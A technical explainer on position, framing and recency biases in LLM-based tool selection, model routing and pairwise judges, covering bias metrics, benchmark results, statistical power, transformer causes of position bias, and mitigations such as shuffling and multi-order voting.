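# Order, framing and recency biases in automated tool and model selection, and how to reduce them

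## How automated selectors choose, and when a difference in choice is a bias

Programs built on large language models often have to choose which tool or model to use. To answer a single request, a program may look up a forecast, query a database, or pass the question to a cheaper or stronger model, and each step can require a choice. A selector is any automatic procedure that picks one option from several, and its candidates are the tools or models it can pick. Very often the selector is itself a language model, which reads a short description of each candidate and writes the name of one.

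Experiments on people and language models have found that choices of this kind can shift with the order of the options, the wording of the facts about them, and the timing of good and bad results. Whether such a shift is a mistake depends on the case. For example, avoiding a tool that failed a minute ago makes sense if the tool is down, but may be a mistake if the failure was due to chance.

### From a request to a tool call

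A tool is a function outside the model, such as a weather service or a calculator. To use one, the model writes the tool's name and inputs, and the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result. The developer gives the model each tool's name, a description of what it does, and notes on its parameters. OpenAI's *Using tools* explains that the model decides from the prompt whether to use a configured tool, though the developer can steer this choice with a setting.

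*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the choice into three steps. Software retrieves a short list of relevant tools from a large collection, then inserts their descriptions into the prompt. The model then reasons about the task and picks a tool.

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) points out that a prompt can hardly hold thousands of tool descriptions, so a retriever first picks a short list. A typical retriever turns the query and each description into a vector (a list of numbers) and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, which is their cosine similarity. The *k* tools with the highest scores make the short list. *ToolWeaver* (2026) compares this to ranking documents in a search engine, and includes older word-matching formulas such as BM25 among the methods in use.

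When a request has two parts, words from one part disturb the retriever's scores for the other. The method in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) therefore has the model first split the request into substeps that each need one capability. For each substep, the retriever scores every tool description, drops those below a threshold and keeps at most *K* of the rest. The model then picks the best fit from these. The method assumes that exactly one tool can solve each substep and that no substep needs another's output.

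Commercial systems work similarly. With Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a feature for its Claude models, the prompt starts with only a search function and any tools the developer chose to preload. To find other tools, the model runs a search that returns the three to five most relevant. The software expands these into full descriptions, and the model chooses among them. In Anthropic's own tests with large tool collections, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5, both since superseded. According to the documentation for Anthropic's agent software, loading all tools at once is typically faster when there are fewer than about ten.

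A bad choice can therefore come from either the retriever or the model. If the retriever leaves the best tool off the short list, the model cannot choose it, however well it reads the list. Testing the model's own choice requires holding the short list fixed. Some designs have no list. In what *ToolWeaver* calls generative selection, each tool has its own token in the model's vocabulary, and the model produces that token directly. List order cannot affect this choice, although other preferences can.

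### Routers, judges and running scores

A router sends each query to one of several models. It usually weighs the expected quality of the answer against the price, so easy questions go to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Some routers are small classifiers that developers train on past queries and graded answers. Others are language models that read a description of each candidate, much as in tool selection.

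A judge model receives a question and two answers and names the better one. Developers use judges to compare systems, produce training data, and pick the best of several drafts. The judge reads one answer before the other, so order can affect its choice, as it can when a model chooses from a list of tools. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats classification, multiple-choice questions and model evaluation as instances of one "selection problem", in which a model chooses the best option from an ordered sequence.

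The simplest selector contains no language model. It records each candidate's past successes and failures, with their times, and always picks the candidate with the best average so far. Suppose two tools do the same job at equal price and speed, but tool A succeeds on 90% of calls and tool B on 80%. The rule tries each tool once and from then on calls whichever has the higher average. There is an 8% chance (0.1 × 0.8) that A fails its trial and B passes. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall back to zero, so the rule calls the worse tool forever. This happens because the rule stops collecting evidence on A after one unlucky call, not because of wording or list order.

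### The invariance test

A selector with access to the success rates of A and B should call A. Each call sent to B instead lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1, so a selector that sends 300 of 1,000 calls to B will average 870 successes instead of 900.

Now change one feature of the presentation, and nothing else. Write *x* for the facts that bear on the choice, and *z* and *z′* for two versions of a feature that does not. The selector passes the test if

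P(choose A | *x*, *z*) = P(choose A | *x*, *z′*).

The test compares probabilities because a language model usually samples its output at random, so the same prompt can yield A on one run and B on the next. One changed answer proves little, so the tester has to run both versions many times and compare how often the model chooses A in each.

For the list, the test is to swap A and B. If A's share of the calls changes only because A moved from first to second, the selector shows an order effect.

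To test the effect of wording, the tester restates the same facts in different words. "Succeeds on 90% of calls" and "fails on 10% of calls" are equivalent when every call either succeeds or fails, but they can leave different impressions. If A succeeds on 90% of calls and B on 80%, A's success rate is only one eighth higher than B's, but B's failure rate is twice A's. A change in choice caused only by such a restatement is a framing effect.

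The order of a tool's past results is irrelevant only if its chance of success never changes. Suppose that it doesn't, and that a selector does not know whether an unlabelled tool is A, which succeeds 90% of the time, or B, which succeeds 80% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and each failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Nine successes and one failure therefore multiply the odds by 1.125⁹ × 0.5, about 1.44, wherever the failure falls. In this case, a selector that trusts the tool less when the failure comes last shows recency bias, which means giving the latest results more weight than they deserve as evidence of the next result. The opposite mistake, perseveration, is staying with a formerly good candidate after the evidence has turned against it.

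The literature on language models also uses "recency bias" for the tendency to repeat a label that appears near the end of the prompt, and Wei and colleagues mention it in that sense. This tendency depends on position in the text, not on when anything happened. The two effects are easy to confuse because a track record printed in chronological order puts the latest result last. A tester can separate them by printing the same dated results in reverse order.

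Passing the test does not make a selector good. One that always picks B passes every version of it and gets 80%.

### Where the test comes from

The idea that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice is much older than language models. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths: 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this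 group chose the certain option.

*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) states the principle of invariance, that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same choice. Two descriptions count as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem. The paper illustrates how invariance fails with statistics on two treatments for lung cancer. The share of respondents who chose radiation therapy was 18% when the figures counted survivors and 44% when they counted deaths. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

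The belief-adjustment model, which Einhorn and Hogarth developed in papers of 1987 and 1992, is useful for understanding how the timing of evidence affects judgment. In the model, as described in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, people who judge evidence piece by piece anchor on their current belief and adjust it for each new item. The higher the current belief, the more the same piece of contrary evidence lowers it. In a simple version, a belief *S* between 0 and 1 rises by (1 − *S*) × *s* after favourable evidence of strength *s*, and falls by *S* × *s* after contrary evidence of strength *s*. For example, a person might start at 0.5 and see one item on each side, both of strength 0.5. If the favourable item comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the contrary item comes first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then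 rises to 0.625. The later item has more influence in both cases, which is a recency effect. If both items point the same way, their order doesn't affect the result.

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993), an experimental test of the model, found a recency effect when the evidence was mixed, and a stronger one when the items of evidence differed more in value. Participants still showed the effect after training meant to help them understand the task.

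Not everyone shows an order effect, though. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had participants estimate a hidden state from four successive signals and varied the position of the one signal that contradicted the other three. Only a quarter to a third of participants showed an order effect, but in that group it was large, with stated beliefs between 25 and 57 percentage points lower when the contradicting signal came last. An average over all participants would have suggested that everyone had a moderate bias, which is a good reason to examine selectors individually as well.

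Language models show the same kinds of dependence as students, although results on students don't settle how a model will behave. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys studies that found models sensitive to order and to equivalent wordings. It traces such biases to human habits in the training text, to training on ratings from people who are biased themselves, and to the architecture. Causal masking lets each position in a text draw only on earlier positions, so it treats early and late items differently whatever the training data contain.

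### When the feature carries information

The invariance test works only if the changed feature is irrelevant, and in a working system it often isn't. The effect is a bias only to the extent that the information in the feature doesn't justify it.

List order is the clearest case, since the list may come from a retriever that ranks by relevance. Suppose that A succeeds on 90% of calls and B on 80%, and that the retriever puts A ahead of B in 70% of its lists. If the selector knows nothing else about the two, following the order is sensible, because always picking the first tool succeeds on 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of calls, compared with 85% for picking at random. Once the selector also has track records long enough to show that A is better, position adds no useful information, and following it succeeds three percentage points less often than always picking A.

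A tool's position can also be a by-product of engineering. OpenAI's tool search puts newly found tools at the end of the context window, the text that the model can draw on, so that the system can reuse stored computation for everything before them. A late position therefore reflects when the search found the tool and is little evidence of how well it fits the task.

A developer could therefore fairly object to tests that shuffle the list of tools. A selector trained on ranked lists may learn to prefer the first entry, and this habit may help in normal service even though it makes the selector fail the test. A simple fix is to print the retriever's score next to each tool. Position then adds no information, so any remaining preference for first place is bias. Blankenstein and colleagues avoid the problem in another way, by comparing tools that can all do the same job.

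A description is also meant to influence the choice. If a provider truthfully adds that its weather service covers only Europe, a selector with a question about Peru should choose another service. This is not a framing effect, because the selector has new information. Promotional wording is harder to classify. "The most reliable weather service" might be true, but any provider can write it, so it deserves very little weight compared with a track record. Even careful restatements can differ in what they imply. For example, "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated. Success and failure rates that add up to 100% leave much less room for such differences.

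How much weight a recent failure deserves depends on how often tools break. Suppose that a broken tool fails on every call and stays broken, that A fails on 10% of calls when it is working, and that B is known to be working. If there was a 2% chance that A broke just before its latest call, and that call failed, the probability that A is broken is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. A's chance of success on the next call falls to roughly 75%, below B's 80%, so the selector should switch after a single failure. If the chance of a break was only 0.1%, A's chance of success is still about 89%, and switching is a mistake. Switching is the better choice when the chance of a break is above 1 in 81, or about 1.2%.

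In an experiment, the tester sets that chance and can say exactly which reaction is right, but the operator of a live service has to estimate the chance from logs. Rules such as sliding windows, which count only a fixed number of the latest results, build in a guess about it, whether or not anyone intended it.

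## Measuring how much list order changes the choice

The order effect is the easiest of these biases to test for, because a tester can reorder a list without changing any fact about the candidates. The test works best when every candidate can do the task, since a capable selector will usually find the only suitable tool wherever it is listed. The tester runs each query several times, with the list in a different order each time, and records which candidate the selector picked and its position. If the tester used only one order and the weather service at the top of the list got 90% of the calls, the cause could be either the service or its position.

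### Rotating or shuffling the list

Five candidates have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so a tester can try only a few. Cyclic rotation repeatedly moves the first candidate in a fixed list to the end, so ABCDE becomes BCDEA, then CDEAB and so on. The five resulting orders put every candidate in every place exactly once. Random permutation shuffles the list before each run, which gives the same balance only on average. In 100 shuffles of five candidates, each comes first about 20 times, but 13 or 27 times would not be unusual.

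Rotation's weakness is that it keeps neighbours together. In the rotations of ABCDE, B comes directly after A in four orders out of five. If A is such a poor match that it makes the next option look good, B gains in those four orders, and the tester will wrongly attribute this to B's description. Shuffling breaks up such pairs. A tester can get the advantages of both methods by shuffling the list once for each query and then using every rotation of the shuffled list. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method based on random Latin squares, which are grids where every option appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row supplies one order.

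Blankenstein and colleagues tried both rotation and shuffling with GPT-3.5-turbo. No tool's share of the calls differed by more than about ten percentage points between the two methods, and they conclude that the choice of method matters little. That conclusion seems a bit too strong, since ten points is half of an even share (20%) and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in 500 runs. They also compared the methods on only one model, an old one.

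### Two measures and their average

To turn the records into numbers, Blankenstein and colleagues compare the selector's choices with a perfectly even split. Write *K* for the number of candidates, *P*ᵢ for the share of choices that went to candidate *i*, and *Q*ⱼ for the share that went to place *j*. The two measures are

candidate bias = ½ × Σ |*P*ᵢ − 1/*K*|

position bias = ½ × Σ |*Q*ⱼ − 1/*K*|

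Both measures are total variation distances, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. Each gives the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. With five candidates, neither can exceed 0.8.

A selector that always picks the first of five tools has position shares of 100% and four zeros, so its position bias is ½ × (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.8. Each tool comes first in one of the five rotations and gets 20% of the calls, so the selector's candidate bias is 0. A selector that always picks tool A, wherever it is in the list, has a candidate bias of 0.8 and a position bias of 0.

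Blankenstein and colleagues also report the average of the two measures as an overall score for each model. Both of these selectors average 0.4. A third selector, which picks A when A is in one of the first three places and otherwise picks whatever comes first, scores 0.4 on each measure and so has the same average. The average therefore doesn't show which bias is present. This matters because shuffling the list would even out the first selector's calls but wouldn't affect the second's.

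Position bias can also be 0 when list order changes the choice. Suppose a selector has two tools, and always takes the first-listed tool for half of the queries and the second-listed tool for the other half. Its position shares are 50% and 50%, so it scores 0, although swapping the tools would change every choice. The pairwise flip rate, which Liu and colleagues use, is the share of pairs of orders that lead to different answers to the same query. Here it is 100%. However, a selector that picks one of the two tools at random also flips half of the time. If the model samples its output at random, the tester needs to know how often two runs with the *same* order give different answers, and count only the flips above that rate as an order effect.

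### Seven models and ten sets of tools

Blankenstein and colleagues built their benchmark from services on RapidAPI, a marketplace for tools that programs call over the internet. They grouped services with similar descriptions, had GPT-4 flag any that couldn't do the same job as the rest, and checked the groups by hand. This gave them 10 clusters of five interchangeable tools, for tasks such as translating text and forecasting the weather. GPT-4 also wrote 100 queries for each cluster, and the researchers removed those that favoured one provider.

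The study tested every query under five rotations of a fixed list, for a total of 500 runs per cluster and 5,000 per model, and ran the full set three times. The models wrote brief reasoning before making at most one tool call. The table gives the averages over all clusters and runs.

| Model | Candidate bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
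| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |

If only the first position gets more than its even share, a position bias of 0.504 means that the model picked the first tool about 70% of the time, and Qwen3's 0.168 means about 37%. Qwen3 has the lowest average of the seven only because order affected it less, since its preference for particular tools was stronger than DeepSeek's.

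In most clusters, the models showed either a strong preference for one tool and little position bias, or the reverse. Blankenstein and colleagues infer that models rely more on position when no tool clearly stands out. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a selector that always picks the same tool must spread its choices evenly across list positions. But a model with no preferred tool could also choose at random and score near zero on both measures. The models mostly didn't do this, which supports the inference.

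Raising GPT-3.5-turbo's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0 to 2 lowered its average bias score from about 0.350 to 0.285. Larger Qwen3 models tended to score lower than smaller ones. The researchers also tested Qwen3 235B with only two, three or four of the tools in one cluster. They divided each of these scores by its maximum, 1 − 1/*K* for *K* tools, because a score of 0.4 is far more extreme with two tools than with five. The bias depended more on which tools they kept than on how many.

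The benchmark is limited to synthetic English queries and tools from one marketplace, and developers have since released newer versions of most of the models. The researchers did not measure how well the tools worked. They also called DeepSeek through an address that always serves the latest version, and the provider updated the model without notice, so one of the later runs used a different model from the others. The researchers noticed that DeepSeek's choices in some clusters varied unusually widely between runs, and they replaced these results with the new ones shown in the table. The same problem could affect any test of a hosted model. A tester can reduce this risk by fixing the model version where the provider allows it, and by interleaving runs of the different orders. If all runs of one order come before all runs of another, an update in between will look like an order effect.

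### Is an even split the right standard?

Blankenstein and colleagues define a perfectly unbiased model as one that picks each of *K* suitable tools with probability 1/*K*. Both of their measures use this standard, but it is much better justified for positions than for candidates.

If order has no effect, the selector picks candidate *i* with the same probability *p*ᵢ wherever it appears in the list. With full rotation, each of five candidates occupies a given place in one fifth of the runs. That place would therefore get (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₅)/5 of the choices, which is one fifth because the probabilities add up to 1. An uneven split over places is therefore evidence of an order effect, even if the selector strongly favours one tool for good reason.

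An even split among candidates is right only if the tools are equally good. Tools A and B from the earlier example can both do the job, but A succeeds more often. A selector that always picks A is the best possible, yet it has a candidate bias of 0.5, the maximum for two tools. One that picks at random has a bias of 0, although more of its calls fail. The tools in the benchmark may not have been equally good either. When Blankenstein and colleagues replaced the model's choice with an even draw, one weather service still got fewer calls than the others, perhaps because the model had trouble using it.

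Their main argument for an even split is fairness to providers. Marketplaces often charge per call, and in the cluster for converting addresses to coordinates, some tools got up to ten times as many calls as others with the same function. This is a reasonable concern for whoever runs a marketplace, but for the developer of a single application, always using one of five equally good tools does no harm as long as that tool stays up. Candidate bias measures how concentrated the calls are, and a developer can't tell whether that concentration is a mistake until someone has measured the quality of the tools.

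### Newer tests of tool choice

Order effects in tool choice still appear in tests with models from 2026. In the simplest test, *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, with pairs of identical listings. Both models chose the first tool roughly 86% of the time and the second roughly 14%, a gap of about 72 percentage points. When the descriptions were equivalent but not identical, the gap for GPT-5.4-nano fell to 47 points. When only one tool covered the region or language the query required, the gap was zero.

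Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models in August and September 2026: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They rotated the list of tools differently from query to query, which balanced the tools' positions across the test without running every query in every order. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials.

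In another of their tests, one of two email tools had an extra field for copying in a second recipient. When the request didn't mention copying anyone, the models picked the first tool in 81% to 100% of trials. When it did, all five models picked the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for small open models choosing from a list of 15 tools. Most requests had a clear right answer, and the larger of these models stayed near 100% accuracy for almost every position of the correct tool, with no consistent preference for the beginning or end of the list. Order seems to matter most when the candidates fit the request about equally well.

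The direction of the effect is harder to predict. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, while OpenAI's models and DeepSeek-V3 mostly picked the first. But in the order-placing test by Li and colleagues, the same Claude model always picked the first tool when only names or descriptions differed. The two tests used different prompts and listings, and either could explain the reversal. Developers therefore can't rely on someone else's results to correct for a model's preferred position.

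Li and colleagues also separate position from other influences with a conditional logit model, a standard way of analysing choices among several options. In their version, the probability of picking the tool in place *i* is

exp(β*x*ᵢ + γᵢ) / Σ exp(β*x*ⱼ + γⱼ),

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if that tool has the feature under study, such as a longer description, and 0 if it doesn't. β measures the pull of the feature, and γᵢ the pull of the place compared with last place. When two tools differed in all parts of their descriptions, the estimates of γ for first place lay between 0.71 and 2.46 in the four models with precise results. For two tools that are otherwise equal, this corresponds to picking the first between 67% and 92% of the time.

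The method fails if the model takes the first tool in every trial. No finite γ then fits the data, and the estimate of β is uninformative because no feature had a chance to change the outcome. For instance, Qwen3.7-Plus always picked the first of two order-placing tools, whichever part of the description differed. A tester who averaged over both list orders would have seen an even split between the two versions and might have concluded that descriptions don't affect this model's choices.

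### Judges that compare two answers

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to choose which model to deploy, so order effects in judges can also affect model selection. When a judge compares two answers, there are only two orders to test.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 judge models in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairs of answers judged by human experts, they measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. For two candidates, this is the same as the position bias defined above, with a maximum of 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a split of about 69% to 31%. Newer and larger models were generally less biased, with exceptions such as GPT-5.4, which scored 0.083 while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013.

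Small differences between these scores deserve caution. If a judge never declares a tie, it can favour a position only by changing its verdict when the answers swap places, so its flip rate must be at least twice its position bias. Llama 3.3 70B breaks this rule on MT-Bench, with a position bias of 0.057 and a flip rate of 0.077. This may be because Norman and colleagues took the two figures from separate runs, or because MT-Bench allows ties.

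Flip rates also depended on the questions. Across 16 judges, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels depend on whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on the harder set. Norman and colleagues cite flip rates of 25% to 50% from earlier studies of judges. The lower medians here suggest some progress, although the earlier studies used different models and questions.

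Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal order bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer would give the same result every time. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased of the judges, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means that repeated runs always agree.

As with tools, results for one task don't carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 on MT-Bench. But in a swap test on SummEval, a collection of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that this model's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary in that test, by 273 cases to 27, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

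Part of this variation may come from how close the two answers are in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that judges show the most position bias when the difference is small. This matches the results for tools. A test on pairs with an obvious winner will therefore make a judge look more robust than it will be when a developer compares two good models.

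A tester can account for both quality and order by adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength and predicts the winner from the difference in strength. *DIAL* (2026) describes this approach. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the strengths of the first and second answers and γ is the advantage of coming first, the first answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*₁ − *s*₂ + γ))). A tester who compares the same pairs in both orders can estimate γ separately from the strengths.

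Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and Li and colleagues switched it off or kept it to a minimum. The evidence so far does not show that reasoning before choosing reduces the effect of order. The models in the Blankenstein study reasoned briefly and still showed strong position bias. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), asking for an explanation before the choice increased the estimated position bias in three small models, and in a fourth it reversed the bias and made it larger. These results do not settle what happens when a frontier model reasons at length.

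### Long lists and questions with a right answer

Research on order effects in language models began largely with multiple-choice questions. Blankenstein and colleagues cite two 2024 papers, one by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka and one by Zheng and colleagues, which found that models' answers changed with the order of the options. The options usually carry letters, so testers can't distinguish a preference for the first place from a preference for the letter A unless they move the letters separately. Tool lists avoid this problem because tools are identified by name instead of by letter.

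Questions with a known answer make it possible to measure how much the order effect reduces accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested ten decision models, which are fast models that take a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option. Developers can use these models to choose a program's next tool call. For each model, Liu and colleagues compared the average accuracy over all tested orders with the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of questions the model got right in *every* tested order. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the worst case was between 13.5% and 64.2% below the average.

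The loss grew with the length of the list. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case when it had to pick a user's intention from 4 options, but only 44.2% with 151 options. Some of this drop may be due to the measure, because Liu and colleagues test as many orders as there are options, which gives the model more chances to fail on a longer list. A model with a 1% chance of error in each order, independently of the others, would get 96% of questions right in all of 4 orders but only 22% in all of 151. Comparing lists of different lengths fairly requires either using the same number of orders for each or using the pairwise flip rate, which doesn't rise just because the tester adds more orders.

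Small effects can also add up when a program makes several choices in a row. On web tasks with at least five steps, the most robust of the ten models had a worst-case success rate that was 88.8% of its average after one step and 53.8% after five.

### How many trials a test needs

Suppose that a tool gets 20% of the calls when it is last in the list and 25% when it is first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a tester needs about

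(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

trials per condition. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5% and the 80%. In round figures this is 1,100 trials with the tool in last place and another 1,100 with it in first place. Larger effects need far fewer: about 290 per condition to tell 20% from 30%, and about 80 to tell 20% from 40%.

Testing for position bias alone takes fewer trials. With full rotation, each place in the list would get 20% of the choices if order had no effect. Because this baseline is known in advance, the tester needs only one set of about 530 trials to detect a first place that gets 25%. The Blankenstein study comes close to this, with 500 runs per cluster.

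These figures assume that the trials are independent, but runs of the same query usually aren't. If a tester runs 100 queries 11 times each, and outcomes for the same query have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,100 runs give about as much information as 1,100 / (1 + 10 × 0.5), or roughly 180, independent trials. At temperature 0, repeating a query in the same order adds almost no information. Adding queries therefore improves the estimate more than adding repeats. The tester can account for this dependence with a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples whole queries, with all their runs, and recalculates the result each time.

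Small samples also inflate total variation distance. Even a selector that picks uniformly at random rarely splits its choices exactly evenly, and the measure counts every deviation as bias. With five candidates, such a selector scores about 0.036 on average after 500 independent trials and about 0.11 after 50. A score of 0.1 is therefore evidence of position bias after 500 trials, but not after 50.

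*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses 29 questions, just about enough to distinguish a judge that prefers the first answer 75% of the time from one with no preference. GPT-4o-mini's 21 of 29 (72%) is statistically significant (*p* = 0.024), while GPT-4.1-mini's 17 of 29 (59%) is not (*p* = 0.458). A significant result for one judge and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the two judges differ. Distinguishing 72% from 59% would take about 180 questions per judge. The paper's conclusion that position bias depends on the judge may well be true, and the much larger study by Norman and colleagues supports it.

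## Reducing the effect of order

A developer who calls a hosted model can reorder the list, repeat the call and compare the answers. Someone who runs the model themselves can also change how it processes the list. Some of these remedies work much better than others, and the causes of the order effect help explain why.

### Why some places get more weight

Current language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* that only two parts of this design depend on a token's position. The causal mask prevents each token from receiving information from later tokens, and the position encoding represents the tokens' relative positions.

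The causal mask biases the model towards the beginning of the text even if every permitted token gets equal weight. In a text of three tokens, the third token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. After two layers, 61% of it comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from itself, because the second token had already absorbed part of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of attention layers, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. They also trained small networks of this type on synthetic data and found a stronger bias towards early items in deeper networks.

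Position encodings often have the opposite effect, because many of them give nearby tokens more weight. Wu and colleagues analyse one that multiplies the weight by e^(−*m*) for each token of distance. After *t* layers, the combined influence is greatest at a distance of roughly *t*/(e^*m* − 1) tokens. With 32 layers and *m* = 0.1, for example, that distance is about 300 tokens. A steeper decay moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the beginning.

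Working models also have residual connections, which carry each token's own information forward alongside the output of attention. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, include these connections in their analysis and find that influence need not concentrate entirely on the first token. In a network of finite depth, the mask, the encoding and the residual connections often produce a U-shaped pattern, in which the beginning and end of the text have more influence than the middle.

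Training data can also make a model favour certain positions. When Wu and colleagues trained networks on data where the right item was always first or last, the networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends. MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models* (2025) quotes Wu's advice to fine-tune a model if its data are known to be biased in this way. However, balanced data did not remove the effect of order in a decision model that Liu and colleagues trained on about 891,000 examples, with the right option equally common in every position. The model averaged 67.9% accuracy, but the share of questions it got right in every tested order was 10.4 points lower.

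Because several effects act in different directions, it is unsurprising that models are biased toward different positions. Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 was right 29.5% of the time when the better answer came first and 76.6% when it came second. For the 110-billion-parameter version, the figures were 87.2% and 75.7%. The theory alone cannot predict these results, because a description that strongly influences the output may also count against the tool it describes.

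### Shuffling the list

The remedy that needs the least computation is to shuffle the candidates before every call. It requires no extra calls, and over many queries each candidate appears in each position about equally often. Blankenstein and colleagues recommend shuffling to counter position bias. It does not change the selector's preference for a position and only stops the same candidate from benefiting every time.

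Shuffling the tool list evens out the advantage of position across many calls, but each choice still depends on the order drawn. Suppose tool A is better than tool B, and a selector picks A in 95% of calls when A is listed first and in 45% when it is second. With shuffling, A gets 70% of the calls overall. But a user whose query draws the second order has only a 45% chance of getting A, and asking again may produce a different choice.

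Shuffling can even lower the success rate if the original order carried information about which tool is better. Suppose again that A succeeds on 90% of calls and B on 80%, with A first in 70% of the retriever's lists. Without shuffling, the selector picks A 80% of the time and succeeds on 88% of calls. With shuffling, it succeeds on 87%. Changing the order on each call also prevents the provider from reusing stored computation for the tool list, because reuse requires the text to stay the same.

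Sorting the tools alphabetically ensures that the same query and tools always produce the same prompt, whatever order the retriever returned. But the tool that sorts into the favoured place then has a permanent advantage, and a provider could rename its tool to get there. A developer can avoid both problems by sorting the list and then shuffling it with a random seed computed from the text of the query. Repeating a query gives the same order, but different queries favour different tools. A slightly reworded query may still get a different answer.

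### Asking under several orders

To make a single choice depend less on the order in which the candidates happen to be listed, the software can ask the model the same question with the candidates in several orders and combine the answers. It can take the majority vote if the model returns only a name, or average the probabilities if the model returns one for each candidate.

Voting makes the final choice more likely to be the candidate the selector picks in most orders. Suppose there are two candidates and the selector finds the better one in 70% of independent calls with shuffled lists. A majority vote is right 78% of the time with three calls and 84% with five. But if the selector is right in only 40% of calls, a three-call vote lowers this to 35%. Voting also can't help a selector that always takes the first candidate, because a full rotation of the list gives every candidate one vote.

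Liu and colleagues measured the effect of averaging probabilities over random orders. The gap between average and worst-case accuracy fell from 10.4 points with one order to 7.0 with two, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. Average accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 68.7%. These results suggest that the extra calls improve consistency much more than average accuracy. They are worthwhile if users expect the same request to get the same result, or if somebody else controls the order of the list, but they may not be for a low-stakes choice among similar tools.

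The calls can run in parallel, so waiting time grows more slowly than computation. On questions with up to ten options, running eight orders took about 81 milliseconds at the median, compared with 36 for one. But the hardware could process about four fifths fewer questions per second.

Rotating the list instead of shuffling it keeps neighbouring options together, which makes it less effective. On MMLU-Pro's exam questions, averaging over all rotations left a gap of 8.7 points, while averaging over eight random orders left 7.8. Both methods work less well on long lists. On one set of user requests, increasing the number of options from 4 to 60 raised the gap from 0.1 to 2.8 points with averaging over eight random orders, and from 0.8 to 11.0 points without averaging.

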